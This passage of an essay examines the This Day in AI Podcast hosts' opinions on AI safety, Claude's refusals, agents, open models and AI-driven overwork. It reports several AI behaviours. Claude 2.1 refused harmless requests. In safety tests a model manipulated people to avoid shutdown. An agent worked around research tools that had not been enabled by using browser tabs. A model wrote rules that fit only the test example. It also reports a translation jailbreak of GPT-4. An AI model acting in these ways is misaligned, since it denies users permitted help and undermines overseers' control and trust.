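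On 5 May the hosts spent nearly ten minutes discussing Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, including false information and machines that might outsmart people. They had already spent 21 minutes on a leaked Google memo about freely available models catching up with Google's and OpenAI's. They thought catastrophe was worth discussing, but they seem to have been at least as worried about losing access to the models.

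### Refusals and Claude 2.1

By October the hosts were more irritated than alarmed. Their episode of 6 October 2023, "AI Safety Gone Mad", covered Meta's AI-generated stickers, which had got "out of control", and problems with how OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 added diversity to people's requests. Under "More Safety Nonsense" they discussed a paper on getting GPT-4 to answer harmful requests by translating them into languages with little training data, such as Zulu.

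The heading is odd, because the paper shows that GPT-4's safeguards were too weak. But the paper does support the hosts in one way, because if a determined person can get around a safeguard with a translation tool, honest users may face most of the refusals.

On 24 November, Sharkey and his co-host discussed Claude 2.1 for about 15 minutes and complained about how bad it had become "thanks to 'safety'". Their best argument is that refusing a harmless request leaves the user without help and protects nobody. Users at the time were sharing an example in which Claude wouldn't explain how to "kill" a Python process, which just means stopping a program.

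Some of the reluctance was deliberate. Anthropic had announced that Claude 2.1 made half as many false statements as the previous version, partly because it more often declined to answer when uncertain. But the hosts were right about the fault. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier versions had often refused unnecessarily. It said the new models did so much less, as they were better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones.

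Two years later, in the This Day in AI Podcast episode of 6 March 2026, Mike still remembered an early Claude that was "incapable of doing anything". But refusals no longer put the hosts off. The previous week's episode had a chapter titled "Why Opus 4.6 is Still the Best", referring to Anthropic's top model at the time.

### The researchers who left

In February 2026 the brothers discussed departures from three AI companies. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had resigned, warning that the world was in peril. Zoë Hitzig had left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, and six of xAI's twelve founders had left by then.

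Mike made most of the attacks on safety researchers in This Day in AI Podcast's *Am I Even Needed Anymore?* (2026). He said they served no purpose, and accused people who left of building personal brands while keeping their shares. He also dismissed tests in which a model had tried to manipulate people to avoid being shut down, because he thought the model was just playing a role.

Chris agreed, but made a narrower argument. He called it "kind of silly" to imagine agents plotting, since an agent only acts when someone prompts it. He said that running it in a loop, so that it keeps going from step to step, is still prompting, and that a model "doesn't have its own goals yet".

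Chris is right that somebody has to start an agent, but that person doesn't choose everything it does next. He had seen this himself in January, when he asked an agent to research and remake an old submarine game, then realised he hadn't switched on the research tools. By the time he came back, it had opened about five background tabs in his browser, done the research there, drawn the graphics and written the game. "It's smarter than I am," he said. Safety researchers worry about what such a resourceful agent would do with a bad goal. Mike's point about role-playing has a similar weakness, because an agent with email access can still send the email while playing a role.

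Hitzig was worried that people told ChatGPT about their illnesses and relationships without expecting anyone to make money from it, a complaint that had little to do with plotting. The hosts mocked her along with others, but they apparently agreed with her. They had called OpenAI's advertising plans "desperate" three weeks earlier, and after describing her concerns Mike added, "We did warn you."

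Chris also said that as agents get better, people will feel more pressure to hand work to them, and that anyone with one good agent can have 10,000. He imagined telling an agent to build the leading company in oil and letting it create all the tasks. He was talking about stress and didn't mention Hendrycks's argument, but what he described is close to it. Hendrycks thinks people could lose control in much the same way, as each company delegates a little more because its rivals do.

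### Better tools and open models

Chris has always cared about whether programmers can control models. In June 2023 he explained to listeners why it was so hard to build an application on GPT-3.5. The application might need an answer in JSON, a strict data format, but the model would put a friendly sentence in front of it, and the program reading the answer would fail. Developers wrote code to clean up the answer or ask again, which could keep a user waiting another 20 or 30 seconds.

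OpenAI had just released function calling, which lets a developer list an application's functions and the type of value each one expects. Chris told listeners it eliminated the problem of badly formed data. He overstated this, because the first version could still return such data, and OpenAI didn't offer a guaranteed format until August 2024. He had a use for function calling at Ortto, where, according to Sharkey and Sharkey, the brothers were working on ways for marketers to describe in ordinary language the customers they wanted.

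By January 2026 Chris thought people could get far more from AI even if the models stopped improving. In This Day in AI Podcast's *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2026), he described giving an agent a logo and a screenshot of Simtheory, and asking it to restyle a browser plug-in to match. It found the files and finished in one attempt, saving him perhaps 15 or 20 minutes. He did this with GPT-5, which he called at least a generation old. He compared AI to electricity, which people also took time to learn to use.

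He probably overstated this. In March he complained that Google's Gemini 3.1 couldn't do even basic work as an agent in Simtheory, where other models did well. Better software clearly helps, but it wasn't enough to make Gemini 3.1 a capable agent.

Chris is also enthusiastic about open models, which anyone can download and run. In February he tried GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on a project he was struggling with. It failed in the same ways as the leading closed models, which he took as a sign that it was roughly their equal, though he admitted the project was a poor test. GLM-5 cost as little as US$0.80 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one). He thought this made it a better choice than the expensive models for routine work such as drafting email replies, and he saw no reason to restrict it to such work "just because it comes from China".

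Open models also address the hosts' old fear that someone would take AI away, because nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. People who worry about misuse object to open models for the same reason.

### Exhaustion, and "my skills are useless"

Early in 2026 Chris was getting more done than ever and was worn out. He said in January that he knew his working day was over when he was staring at the screen, even though the AI had already done the next step and he only had to test it. He had to check every result, and seeing one often changed his mind about what he wanted. Two agents on the same project could interfere with each other, which made it hard to keep one agent's changes and discard the other's.

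He still rejected the idea, then popular online, that AI would make a few people rich and crush the rest. "Life has never been like that," he said. He thought that some people do well from a new technology and some don't, but society as a whole becomes more capable. That reasonably describes the past over several decades, but it wouldn't be much comfort to someone who lost their job in the first decade.

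Three weeks later he was less calm. He was neglecting his backyard and most other things, and said he had wondered several times that week whether he was needed. He also described an evening when he had a feature working at nine, decided to change its design, and by two in the morning had about 30 altered files and nothing that worked. He had thousands of lines of code to check and thought he might abandon all of it.

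Mike then summarised a Harvard Business Review article about research that found workers with AI tools took on more work and became more tired. The brothers' experience fits that finding, though they also had a late product to finish. Chris still expected change elsewhere to be slow, because workers would need better tools and a lot of training. Later that month, the payments company Block laid off 4,000 people, and the hosts thought AI probably wasn't the real reason. They titled the last chapter "The AI Job Apocalypse Isn't Real", according to the This Day in AI Podcast listing.

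Chris made the remark about useless skills a week after that, on 6 March. He had been helping people who wanted their own MCP servers. One needed a searchable database of about 250 podcasts and other documents. An agent worked out how to download everything and built the index and search tools, without Chris writing any code. The brothers had planned to make videos teaching people to code such servers, but he now thought that was pointless and that people needed to know what they wanted and how to ask for it. "I say this as a programmer, my skills are useless," he said.

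Mike objected that experienced engineers underestimate how much their knowledge improves their instructions, especially on a project they know well. Chris told him he was wrong and said you could point an agent at an unfamiliar project, have it map the code, and then have it write instructions for adding, testing and releasing features. He thought even the programmers who reportedly earned $400,000 a year looking after old Fortran systems were doomed, and Mike gave in.

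He gave in too quickly, because Chris supplied the evidence for his side about 15 minutes later. Chris said that when something isn't working as well as it should, he looks at the code and often finds that the model has written rules to match the exact example he gave it. He calls the model an idiot and tells it to have a cheap language model make the decision instead. Someone who couldn't read code might test the same example, see it work and release the program. So Chris still needs to be able to recognise bad code, even if he may no longer need to type code himself.

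The brothers' own schedule supports this. In February Chris joked that they had all this amazing AI and still couldn't finish the new version of Simtheory. In March they promised it in two weeks and asked listeners to suggest a punishment if they missed the date.

Chris's mood had changed by then. He said he was exhilarated and barely sleeping, and wanted to get back to his five tabs to see what the agents had done. But he hadn't solved the problem he described in January. He said five tabs was about his limit, and that after a break he struggled to remember what he needed to review.

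### Does selling AI affect their judgement?

A pause in AI development, or models that refused too many requests, would have hurt Simtheory's business. But the hosts were already worried about losing access to AI eight months before they launched Simtheory. They were building with GPT-4 at the time, so they had an interest in keeping that access as developers, though not yet as sellers.

The conflict is more obvious in their predictions about work. In February Chris said companies wouldn't get the full benefit from ordinary ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot and would need better tools. In March Mike predicted that people would do nearly everything in an AI workspace such as Simtheory, and that simple business applications would fall "to absolute zero" within five years. Chris went further and claimed he could gradually replace the interface of almost any company's software, with or without the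 maker's help. The brothers had just copied Trello, which is much easier than moving a hospital's records without losing any. The episode notes include Chris's line about useless skills below an invitation to join Simtheory.

On the other hand, the brothers tell listeners plenty that could put a customer off, including the exhaustion and the wasted nights. Chris added the expensive GPT-5.4 Pro to Simtheory, then deleted it in a panic because he was afraid of accidentally spending $1,000 in a few minutes. His comparisons of models are useful because he uses several companies' models every day and has no reason to favour one. Daily use helps less with his other opinions, because he can't learn from it how a much more powerful system would behave or what employers will do with staff they no longer need.

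The dated episodes stop a month after the sale to Canva, too soon to show whether the new job has changed what Chris says.
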